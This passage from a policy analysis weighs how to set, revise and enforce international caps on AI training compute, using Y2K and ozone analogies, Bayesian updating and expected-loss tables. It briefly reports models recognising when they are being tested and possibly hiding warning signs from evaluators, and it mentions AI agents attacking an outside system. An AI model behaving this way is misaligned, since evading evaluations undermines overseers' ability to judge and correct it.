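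Giving these countries a vote would make that demand easier to defend. The parties could copy the Multilateral Fund's double majority and require the approval of most countries without frontier developers before raising the cap. Those countries would then have a say over any increase in the risk to their own people. But they could also block a higher cap that would have been safe, so the parties would also need to give them a share of the benefits.

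## Planning for pressure to raise a cap that seems to work

Companies that want to train larger models can list the runs that a cap has stopped, and they bear losses from the delay every year. But nobody can point to a catastrophe that the cap may have prevented. After several years without one, more people may conclude that the danger was never real and that the parties should raise the cap.

### Two meanings of the prevention paradox

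In 1981 the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described the "prevention paradox", which is that a measure can bring a large benefit to a population but very little to each person in it. Seat belts save many lives, yet almost everyone who fastens one today would have arrived safely without it. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* explains that public support for such measures may be weak even when people accept that they work.

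If a compute cap lowered the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, it would save about eight million lives on average. But each person's chance of survival would rise by only one in a thousand, and some people might prefer a better model next year.

Many people now use the term instead to mean that a successful precaution tends to look unnecessary because the harm did not happen. Chapman (2001), in *The paradox of prevention*, writes that prevention "succeeds when nothing happens". Australian road deaths fell from 3,321 in 1981 to 1,759 in 1999, but the people who would otherwise have died don't know it. Statisticians can still measure that fall, which they can't do for a catastrophe that could happen only once, because the count is zero with or without the cap.

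This later version of the paradox is the bigger threat to a cap. Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, expects a similar reaction whenever AI progress stalls, with politicians relaxing, industry asking for looser rules, and people who warned of rapid progress losing credibility. He advises advocates not to overstate how soon the danger will arrive. Supporters of a cap who predict a disaster by a particular date would make the cap easier to abolish if that date passed without one.

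### The year-2000 problem and the ozone layer

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so they could misread 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion to $500 billion on repairs, and 1 January 2000 passed with few serious failures. People still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster.

Quiggin (2004), in *The Y2K scare*, argues that most of the money spent preparing for Y2K was wasted. Italy's coordinating body did not meet until February 1999, Eastern Europe almost ignored the problem, and many small firms only fixed what broke, yet none of them had much trouble. Quiggin, an economist who had expressed doubts before the event, adds that the evidence was available in time. The consultancy Gartner had expected about a third of the failures during 1999, but he found no reports that year of a critical system failing.

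In *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, Thomas (2017) defends the repairs. He led this work at the consultancy Deloitte, which made money from it, but he cites faults that engineers found in advance. When a Swedish nuclear plant set its clocks forward to 1 January 2000, the computers shut down the reactor. Engineers also missed some faults. Software in nine British hospitals miscalculated women's ages, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong Down's syndrome screening results.

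Thomas thinks late starters did well because others had already made suppliers correct their products and had developed cheap repair tools. Quiggin replies that, in that case, Australia could have waited too. Waiting would have worked for one country, but not for every country, because somebody had to do the early work.

The market research company IDC estimated that the hype cost $70 billion, Barton reported in the *New Zealand Herald*. The head of New Zealand's preparations objected that IDC had relied on countries such as Russia and Vietnam, which depended less on computers. Even if IDC was right, $70 billion is less than a quarter of the total. It seems likely that the faults were real and the world spent too much on them.

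This dispute would be harder to settle for a compute cap. Engineers could test a computer by changing its clock, and economists could compare countries that prepared with countries that didn't. Under a cap, nobody would be allowed to train a model above the limit to see what happens, and an irreversible catastrophe would leave no unharmed country for comparison.

The dispute also affects trust in experts. According to The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*, climate change deniers and vaccine opponents cite the quiet New Year of 2000 as a reason to ignore expert warnings.

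Ozone protection has avoided most of this doubt because scientists can measure how the danger is changing. *What would have happened to the ozone layer* simulates a world in which nobody regulated ozone-depleting chemicals and their production grew by 3% a year. In the simulation, 17% of the ozone the world had in 1980 is gone by 2020, and 67% by 2065.

The World Meteorological Organization's (WMO) *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the amount of ozone-depleting chemicals above Antarctica has fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to the level before the ozone hole. If current policies continue, WMO expects the ozone layer to recover by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica.

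Governments tightened the Montreal Protocol several times after 1987, so a precaution that works does not always lose support. Substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals helped by making the rules cheaper to follow. The parties to a compute cap have no comparable substitute, but they could publish a yearly measurement of how close permitted models are to dangerous abilities. People could then see whether the danger was growing or shrinking, even if no harm had occurred.

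### What a quiet year shows

Bayes' rule shows how much a quiet year should change people's minds. Suppose the parties are considering a higher cap and give equal odds to its being dangerous or safe. They then go a year under the existing cap without a serious incident. They think the chance of such a year was 98% if the higher cap would be dangerous and 99% if it would be safe. The probability that it would be dangerous is now

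(0.5 × 0.98) / (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 0.497

After one year without a serious incident, the probability has fallen from 50% to 49.7%. Such a year was almost equally likely in either case, because it involved only models within the existing cap, which would probably have caused no serious incident either way. If every year is like this one, the probability will take more than a century to fall to 25%.

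The next table compares this with other kinds of evidence, each starting from equal odds. All the probabilities are invented. A "good" test finds a warning sign 60% of the time if the higher cap would be dangerous, and gives a false alarm 10% of the time if that cap would be safe.

| What the parties observe | Chance if the higher cap would be dangerous | Chance if it would be safe | New probability that it would be dangerous |
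|---|---|---|---|
| One quiet year | 98% | 99% | 49.7% |
| Ten quiet years | 82% | 90% | 47% |
| A year with a serious incident | 2% | 1% | 67% |
| A good test finds nothing | 40% | 90% | 31% |
| A good test finds a warning sign | 60% | 10% | 86% |

A serious incident is twice as likely if the higher cap would be dangerous, so one incident offsets the evidence from about 68 quiet years. A single clean test lowers the probability that the higher cap would be dangerous more than ten quiet years do. But a clean test is weaker evidence if models can recognize when they are being tested, as GPT-6 Astra did around half the time. If dangerous models hide half of the warning signs, a clean test lowers the probability only to 44%.

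### Evidence that should move the cap

Tests should therefore count for much more than the passage of time. Under a strict cap, researchers can test older models trained with more compute than the cap allows, which show what large runs could do with the methods of their day. They can compare these with new models trained at the cap, which show what better methods can do with less compute. If new models start to match the most worrying abilities of the older ones, the parties have a reason to lower the cap, even if nobody has been hurt.

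Investigators should examine incidents such as the breaches of 2026 in the same way. If the model responsible took 10^26 FLOP to train, the incident is direct evidence about runs of that size. It is only indirect evidence about a cap of 10^24 FLOP, because its relevance to that cap depends on how soon better methods could produce a similar model within the limit. A breach by a model trained at the cap would be a much stronger reason to lower it.

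Progress in safety research can justify a higher cap even if the danger point stays where it is, because it can make a dangerous model less likely to cause a catastrophe. That reduction is hard to measure, and a good score on a safety benchmark isn't enough to establish it. Evidence would be more convincing if independent teams had repeatedly tried and failed to defeat the safety methods on models larger than the ones used to develop them.

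### A fixed cap becomes looser

Even if the parties refuse to raise the cap, it becomes less strict as training methods improve. If methods improve tenfold a year, the cap will be effectively a hundred times looser after two years without incident, and raising it tenfold at that point would make it a thousand times looser than when it was set.

A minimum wage fixed in dollars similarly loses value as prices rise, so some governments adjust it automatically. The parties could do the same for a cap. Each year, their experts would estimate how much compute it takes to match a chosen reference model, and the cap would fall by the same proportion as that estimate unless the parties voted to stop it. Anyone who wanted a looser cap would then have to win that vote, rather than just block a vote to lower a fixed cap.

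Automatic reductions would soon reach a practical limit. If training methods became ten times more efficient each year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would fall to 10^22 in two years, and a violator could do that much training in 90 days with one or two H100s. Inspectors could not prevent this, so the parties would have to rely more on limiting research into better methods.

Lifting a cap can also cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Leicht points out that computing power keeps getting cheaper while AI progress stalls, so progress may be explosive when it resumes. If the world's AI computing capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, then after three years under a cap developers would have about 36 times as much as at the start. Abolishing the cap would let them use all of it at once, along with three years of better methods. If the parties decide that a higher cap is safe, they should raise it in small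 steps.

### How AI commitments have fared

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, the company would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

In July, the European Union postponed duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Most of these duties would have applied from August 2026. The new dates are December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026).

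These cases show that cost and competition can weaken a commitment before anyone knows whether it works. Neither is an example of the prevention paradox, because the European duties had not yet taken effect and Anthropic was worried about its competitors. A cap would face pressure from cost and competition as well as the paradox.

The American public is more cautious than its government. In polls cited by 80,000 Hours, four in five Americans want to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. Two-thirds think AI is advancing too quickly, and only 2% think too slowly. President Trump opposes both pacing and binding regulation. After the November elections, Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House of Representatives, but overriding his veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

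These polls may overstate how much support a cap would keep, since nobody has yet lived under one. 80,000 Hours, which favours regulation, thinks the Hugging Face attack and the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon did most to build support in Congress. It guesses that Congress will need another shock before it can override a veto. If support depends on shocks, a cap that prevents them will also remove the reminders of why people wanted it.

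### Rules for raising and lowering the cap

The American debt limit shows that a legal ceiling can rise repeatedly. Congress set an overall limit of $45 billion on federal debt in 1939 and has raised, extended or redefined it about 80 times since 1960. In July 2025 it raised the limit by $5 trillion, to $41.1 trillion.

Congress had little choice, because the debt limit applies to borrowing for spending it has already approved. If Congress refuses to raise the limit, the government may be unable to pay its bills. Keeping a compute cap for another year would normally cause no such crisis, but it could if companies had borrowed hundreds of billions of dollars to build data centres for training runs above the cap. The parties should therefore warn investors not to count on an increase.

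Scheduled reviews give the parties a regular time to consider the evidence, so they don't have to respond to every complaint. Scientists assess the state of the ozone layer every four years. For the 2026 assessment, a timetable from NOAA, the American ocean and atmosphere agency, has second drafts due in January, outside reviews in April and the finished report in December. That schedule is too slow for AI. If methods improved tenfold a year, they would improve about eightfold between the second draft and the finished report, and 10,000-fold between one assessment and the next. The parties need at least a yearly review and a way to act between reviews.

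They could also agree in advance on what evidence would justify a change. For example, they might raise the cap only if permitted models pass certain tests and independent teams confirm the results, and lower it if a permitted model attacks an outside system. This makes it harder to treat a year without incidents as proof of safety. The tests will need updating, though, because developers learn to do well on them and new dangers appear. Anthropic's policy change shows that written criteria offer little protection if the organisation they restrict can rewrite them.

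A stricter voting rule for raising the cap than for lowering it would protect against the more dangerous mistake, but it would also block some safe increases. Suppose five governments vote independently, and each makes the right decision 70% of the time.

| Votes needed to raise the cap | Chance of approving a dangerous increase | Chance of approving a safe increase |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 16% | 84% |
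| 4 of 5 | 3% | 53% |

If dangerous and safe proposals are equally common, the stricter rule is better when approving a dangerous increase is more than about 2.3 times as bad as rejecting a safe one. Real governments influence one another, so a fourth vote would protect them less than the table suggests.

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States or China can veto a reduction as easily as an increase. The parties could instead let either government order a temporary reduction if it published its evidence. The reduction should expire unless others confirm it, since a government might use this power to stop a rival's training run.

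### When a mistaken cap stays in place

A cap that is too low could survive for decades because nobody can show that it is unnecessary. Quiggin noticed this problem with the year-2000 repairs, where officials could always credit the repairs for the lack of failures. Officials risked almost nothing by recommending expensive repairs, but they risked blame for any breakdown if they recommended waiting. Officials overseeing a compute cap would have similar reasons to reject every increase, even if industry and the public wanted one.

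The American ban on civilian supersonic flight over land may have lasted too long. The government introduced it in 1973 because of sonic booms, and President Trump ordered its repeal in 2025. The ban limited speed rather than noise, so manufacturers had little reason to develop quieter supersonic aircraft. A compute cap also limits a proxy for risk, and developers might have less reason to make large models safe if no safety evidence could get them permission to train one.

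Quiggin suggests giving someone the official job of arguing against the consensus, as the Catholic Church did with its "devil's advocate" in decisions about sainthood. He also wants governments to evaluate precautions afterwards. At each review of the cap, a separate team could argue that the level is too low and propose experiments to test its case. Another could argue that it is too high, because pressure can come from both sides.

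### Adaptive speed limits

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) examines how a regulator should control a technology that might be dangerous. People learn about it by scaling it up, which risks irreversible harm, and by waiting, which delays the benefits. The developer may know more than the regulator, and it cares more about the possible gains or less about the harms than society does.

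The MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, which restricts how far the technology can advance in each period based on what the regulator has learned so far. The regulator sets the limit at the pace it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, and the developer can go more slowly without a penalty. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other system of limits or taxes guarantees a better result in the worst case, whatever the developer has learned and however much it likes risk.

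For example, suppose one step brings society a gain of 10 if the technology is safe and a loss of 30 if it is dangerous, while the developer gains 10 or loses 5. Society should take the step if the chance of danger is below 25%, but the developer would take it if the chance is below 67%. The limit therefore has to stop a developer who is too eager. If the developer holds back when the limit would let it proceed, it must think the chance of danger is above 67%, and its caution benefits everyone.

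Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, when the technology has a finite number of levels, this is the only time-consistent policy with the same guarantee. Under a time-consistent policy, the regulator never has a reason to replace the rest of the plan, whatever has happened so far. But parties that promised to keep a cap fixed for ten years might learn something in the third year that made them want to break the promise.

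In the model, the speed limit can stop rising but never falls, because nobody can undo an advance in the technology. But the limit applies to the level of the technology rather than to FLOP. If developers can reach the same level with a tenth of the compute, keeping the speed limit constant means lowering the compute cap to a tenth of its previous value.

The paper leaves open where the limit should be. Koh and Sanguanmoo call the 2023 letter asking for a pause "premature" in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm. That record is better evidence about larger models than a year without significant harm under a cap, because developers had trained those models. However, Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote this in early June 2026, less than six weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

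The regulator's goals in the model also never change, whereas a real government may change after an election or give in to lobbying. An adaptive rule gives such a government more opportunities to raise the cap for bad reasons, because the government can reinterpret the evidence at every review. The parties would still need published criteria and a stricter voting rule for increases.

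## Comparing four cap levels with numbers

Someone choosing between caps of 10^24, 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP can use a single calculation that accounts for the losses from setting the cap too low or too high, as well as cheating and enforcement. The results show how the choice depends on the inputs, but they are not a recommendation, because all the inputs are illustrative.

### Expected loss at each cap

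The calculation reuses the normal distribution centred on 10^27 FLOP, with a standard deviation of 1.5 factors of ten. As before, L is the fixed loss from a cap that is too high, adjusted for the chance of catastrophe, and a is the loss for each factor of ten by which a cap is too low. The calculation initially assumes that everybody obeys the cap and that enforcement is free.

A cap of 10^25 FLOP is two orders of magnitude, or 1.33 standard deviations, below the centre. The chance that this cap is too high, F, is the share of a normal distribution below that point, which is 9.1%.

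The next step is the expected shortfall, S, which is the average number of factors of ten by which the cap is too low. It counts as zero whenever the cap is too high. For a normal distribution,

S = σ × φ(z) + (μ − c) × (1 − F)

where μ is the centre and c the cap, both in powers of ten, σ is the standard deviation, z is (c − μ)/σ, and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z. For the 10^25 cap, this gives 1.5 × 0.164 + 2 × 0.909, or about 2.1.

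The expected loss, in units of a, is then

S + (L/a) × F

With a loss ratio of 10, the 10^25 cap has an expected loss of 2.06 + 10 × 0.091, or about 3.0. The table shows the same calculation for the other caps and for loss ratios of 1 and 100.

| Cap | Chance of being too high | Expected shortfall (factors of ten) | Expected loss, ratio 1 | Expected loss, ratio 10 | Expected loss, ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
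| 10^24 FLOP | 2.3% | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 9.1% | 2.1 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 11.2 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 25% | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.8 | 26.5 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 50% | 0.6 | 1.1 | 5.6 | 50.6 |

Of the four caps, 10^27 FLOP is best for ratios below about 2.5, 10^26 for ratios between about 2.5 and 5.2, 10^25 for ratios between about 5.2 and 14, and 10^24 for higher ratios. A ratio of 100 would justify a cap even lower than 10^24.

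Raising the loss ratio about sixfold, from 2.5 to 14, moves the choice from the loosest cap to the strictest. The earlier growth estimates gave ratios of 12, 400 and 2,400. Only at 12, the ratio for people who expect safe models to double the economy, is 10^25 a better choice than 10^24, and then only slightly.

The probability of catastrophe also affects which cap is best, because it multiplies the loss ratio. Gan tries values of 75%, 25%, 10% and 5% in his model of an AI takeoff, and the median answers in surveys of AI researchers range from 5% to 10%. If the loss ratio would be 100 were catastrophe certain, the best cap is 10^24 FLOP at a probability of 75% or 25%, 10^25 FLOP at 10%, and 10^26 FLOP at 5%.

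Parties that are unsure about L can use its average, because the expected loss rises linearly with L. If they know a and think L/a is equally likely to be 10 or 100, they should use the average ratio of 55, which favours the 10^24 cap. Choosing 10^24 adds only 0.3a to their expected loss if the ratio is 10, whereas choosing 10^25 adds 5.9a if it is 100.

### Adding covert training and enforcement

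Now suppose that somebody might secretly train a model with 10^27 FLOP. The danger point has a 50% chance of lying below that level. With a 5% chance of such a run under the 10^25 cap, the probability that anyone trains a dangerous model rises from 9.1% to

9.1% + 5% × (50% − 9.1%) = 11.2%

At a loss ratio of 100, the expected loss rises from 11.2a to 13.2a. Under the stricter 10^24 cap, it is 5.3a plus about 0.48a for each percentage point of risk of a covert run. The two caps have the same expected loss when that risk is about 17%, and the 10^24 cap is worse when the risk is higher.

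The stricter cap can tolerate a higher chance of a covert run when compared with the looser ones. It remains better than a perfectly obeyed 10^26 cap until that chance reaches 44%, and better than a perfectly obeyed 10^27 cap until it reaches 95%. At a loss ratio of 10, the 10^25 cap was already the best of the four, but it is worse than a perfectly obeyed 10^26 cap once its own chance of a covert run exceeds 19%.

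Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may have to weigh the risk that a covert project builds superintelligence against the risk of ending the agreement and building it themselves. If developers would train with 10^27 FLOP once the agreement ended, ending it would raise the chance of a dangerous run to 50%. On this measure, staying under the 10^24 FLOP cap is safer unless a covert run is certain. A government might still leave so that it builds the system before a rival does, but this calculation doesn't account for who builds it.

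Enforcement has a smaller effect. Suppose it costs 0.01a per year for a cap of 10^27 FLOP, 0.03a for 10^26, 0.1a for 10^25 and 0.3a for 10^24. If a is $500 billion, the strictest cap costs $150 billion a year to enforce, at least five times the earlier rough estimate for inspecting data centres. Including these costs doesn't change the order of the four caps at any of the three loss ratios. It only raises the ratio at which the 10^24 cap overtakes the 10^25 cap, from about 14 to 17.

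At a ratio of 100, the 10^24 cap would keep its advantage over the 10^25 cap unless enforcing it cost almost $3 trillion a year more. Under the 10^24 cap, reducing the chance of a covert run by one percentage point is worth 0.48a, which is more than the entire cost of enforcement in this example.

### Moving the danger point

The next table returns to full compliance and free enforcement, and varies the centre and spread of the distribution.

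| Centre | Standard deviation (factors of ten) | Chance that 10^24 is too high | Chance that 10^27 is too high | Best of the four, ratio 10 | Best of the four, ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 1.5 | 25% | 91% | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 0.75 | 0.003% | 50% | 10^26 | 10^25 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1.5 | 2.3% | 50% | 10^25 | 10^24 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 3 | 16% | 50% | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 10^29 FLOP | 1.5 | 0.04% | 9.1% | 10^27 | 10^25 |
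| 10^31 FLOP | 1.5 | 0.0002% | 0.4% | 10^27 | 10^27 |

Halving or doubling the spread changes the choice by at most one cap level. Moving the centre has a larger effect, because the best cap changes in proportion to it. At a loss ratio of 100, raising the centre from 10^27 to 10^31 FLOP changes the choice from the strictest cap to the loosest.

Estimates of the centre differ by far more than that. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that training artificial general intelligence takes about 10^36.5 FLOP, with a range from 10^33 to 10^41. It takes these figures from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who compared AI training with the computation done by human brains and by evolution. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) points out that Cotra's comparisons run from about 10^24 FLOP, for one human lifetime, to 10^50, for all the animals that have ever lived. The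 comparisons also rely on the same fairly narrow estimate of how much computation a brain performs, so the real uncertainty is even wider.

If we treat the range in *GATE* as a 90% interval for the danger point, the standard deviation is about 2.4 factors of ten. A cap of 10^27 FLOP would then have only a 0.004% chance of being too high, and it would be the best of the four caps for any loss ratio up to about 30,000.

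There are two reasons not to accept them. A model could be dangerous well before it can do everything a person can, and Cotra's estimate assumes the methods of 2020, which have since improved. If methods improved threefold a year for six years, the centre would fall to 10^33.6 FLOP, and 10^27 would still be the best of the four caps at a ratio of 100. If they improved tenfold a year, the centre would fall to 10^30.5 and the best cap would be 10^25.

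The best cap also depends on how quickly training methods improve. Suppose the danger point with today's methods is centred on 10^30 FLOP with a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude, the loss ratio is 100, and the cap has to last three years. The best of the four caps is then 10^26 FLOP if methods don't improve, 10^25 if they improve threefold a year, and 10^24 if they improve tenfold a year.

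The cap may affect how fast training methods improve. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) lists past improvements in these methods and counts how many of them researchers could have developed under a given cap. Excluding improvements that needed almost no computation, it projects that the median one will take about 10^24 FLOP to develop by 2028 if present trends continue. The strictest cap might then block about half of these improvements, and a cap of 10^27 FLOP far fewer. If methods improved enough under the 10^25 cap to lower the centre from 10^27 to 10^26.5 FLOP, the chance that this cap is too high would rise from 9.1% to 16%. The table omits this effect, so it makes the looser caps look somewhat safer than they are.

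The centre of the distribution therefore changes the ranking most, followed by the loss ratio. Varying the loss ratio across the range from the growth estimates, 12 to 2,400, moves the choice by only one step, although the ratio matters much more if it is below 14. Covert training matters if the chance of it rises steeply as the cap falls, and the cost of inspections hardly matters.

### What advocates of strict and loose caps disagree about

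Part of the disagreement is about which systems count as dangerous, and the answer affects where the centre lies. Aguirre's 10^27 FLOP cap in *Keep the Future Human* is meant to prevent runaway superintelligence. He accepts that it might allow some powerful and dangerous systems, which he would manage with other rules. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute also worries about less capable systems, such as an automated AI researcher. If Aguirre's narrower definition puts the centre 100 times higher, at 10^29 FLOP, the best of the four caps at a ratio of 10 rises from 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP.

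They disagree less about algorithmic progress. Aguirre concedes that better methods may eventually require a lower limit. He cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance fell 2.5-fold each year, and says a compute limit would not stay useful for long if the most capable systems followed the same trend.

The case for 10^25 FLOP depends more on how often the parties can revise the cap. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* says regulatory proposals often cite that level, but doesn't derive it from an estimate of either loss. It proposes that a panel of experts revise the level regularly and keep a substantial safety margin. Someone who trusts the panel to revise the cap every year can start with a higher one.

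Advocates also differ about a, the value of the models that a low cap forbids. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute notes that some people might want a cap low enough to stop any model from surpassing existing ones, for example because they fear for jobs. For them, a safe but more capable model may be harmful, in which case a would be zero or negative. They would choose the strictest cap even if they saw no risk of catastrophe, so evidence about the danger point wouldn't change their minds.

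Scher and colleagues argue mainly from the size of the catastrophe, which determines the loss ratio. They call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable and point out that governments take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely, for example in the nuclear industry. A risk one hundredth as likely would be 0.1%. Under the distribution used here, their cap has a 2.3% chance of being too high, so it would meet that standard only if a dangerous model had less than about a 4% chance of causing extinction.

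They could reply that the danger point is probably higher than this distribution assumes. If the distribution had the same spread but was centred on about 10^28.6 FLOP, the chance that their cap is too high would fall to 0.1%. But 10^25 FLOP would also be safer, so 10^24 would remain the better choice only if the loss ratio exceeded about 150. An advocate who considers 10^24 very safe must therefore assume a larger loss from catastrophe to justify stopping there.

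### Checks for judging someone else's calculation

A reader can test a published calculation without repeating all of it.

- Find the baseline. An analyst who measures the benefits given up against a world with no agreement, and the catastrophe loss against a perfectly placed cap, has added two figures that don't belong together. If the analysis never states a baseline, its total means very little.

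- See whether the benefits stop at the danger point. In the example, raising the cap from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP recovers an average of 2.4 factors of ten of safe training. An analyst who credits the increase with all three has counted benefits from models that might cause the catastrophe. With that mistake, 10^27 would beat 10^26 at loss ratios of up to 4, when it should do so only up to 2.5.

- Ask who is supposed to obey. Gan states openly that his model assumes the AI lab follows the rule, but other analysts may leave the same assumption unstated. A calculation that includes cheating should give a separate chance of it at each cap, because a single figure for all of them hides the main disadvantage of a strict one. It should also say what happens after inspectors find a violation. Koopmanschap and Barten leave that question open.

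- Look for a loss without a limit on one side only. If L is infinite and a is finite, the lowest cap on the list always wins, and the rest of the calculation is decoration. An analyst can make the opposite mistake by counting centuries of extra life among the benefits of AI while valuing extinction at only the years people have left without it.

- Check the date of the danger point. An estimate based on today's methods is too high for a cap that has to last three years. The analysis should state how fast it expects methods to improve and when the parties will next revise the cap.

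- Compare the precision of the answer with that of the inputs. Scher and colleagues describe many of the numbers in their draft treaty as guesses, and nobody has better ones. At a loss ratio of 10, the three strictest caps in the example have expected losses within 0.8a of one another, and moving the centre by one factor of ten in either direction changes which cap is best. An analyst with inputs like these can't justify a recommendation of 10^24.8 FLOP.

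- Find out whether a robustness test could have failed. When Gan lowers the full-speed risk from 75% to 5%, the minimum productivity of safety research that his policies need doesn't change. He explains that this is because the permitted monthly risk falls in the same proportion. The result is correct, but it doesn't show that a regulator with a fixed risk limit could ignore the difference between 75% and 5%.
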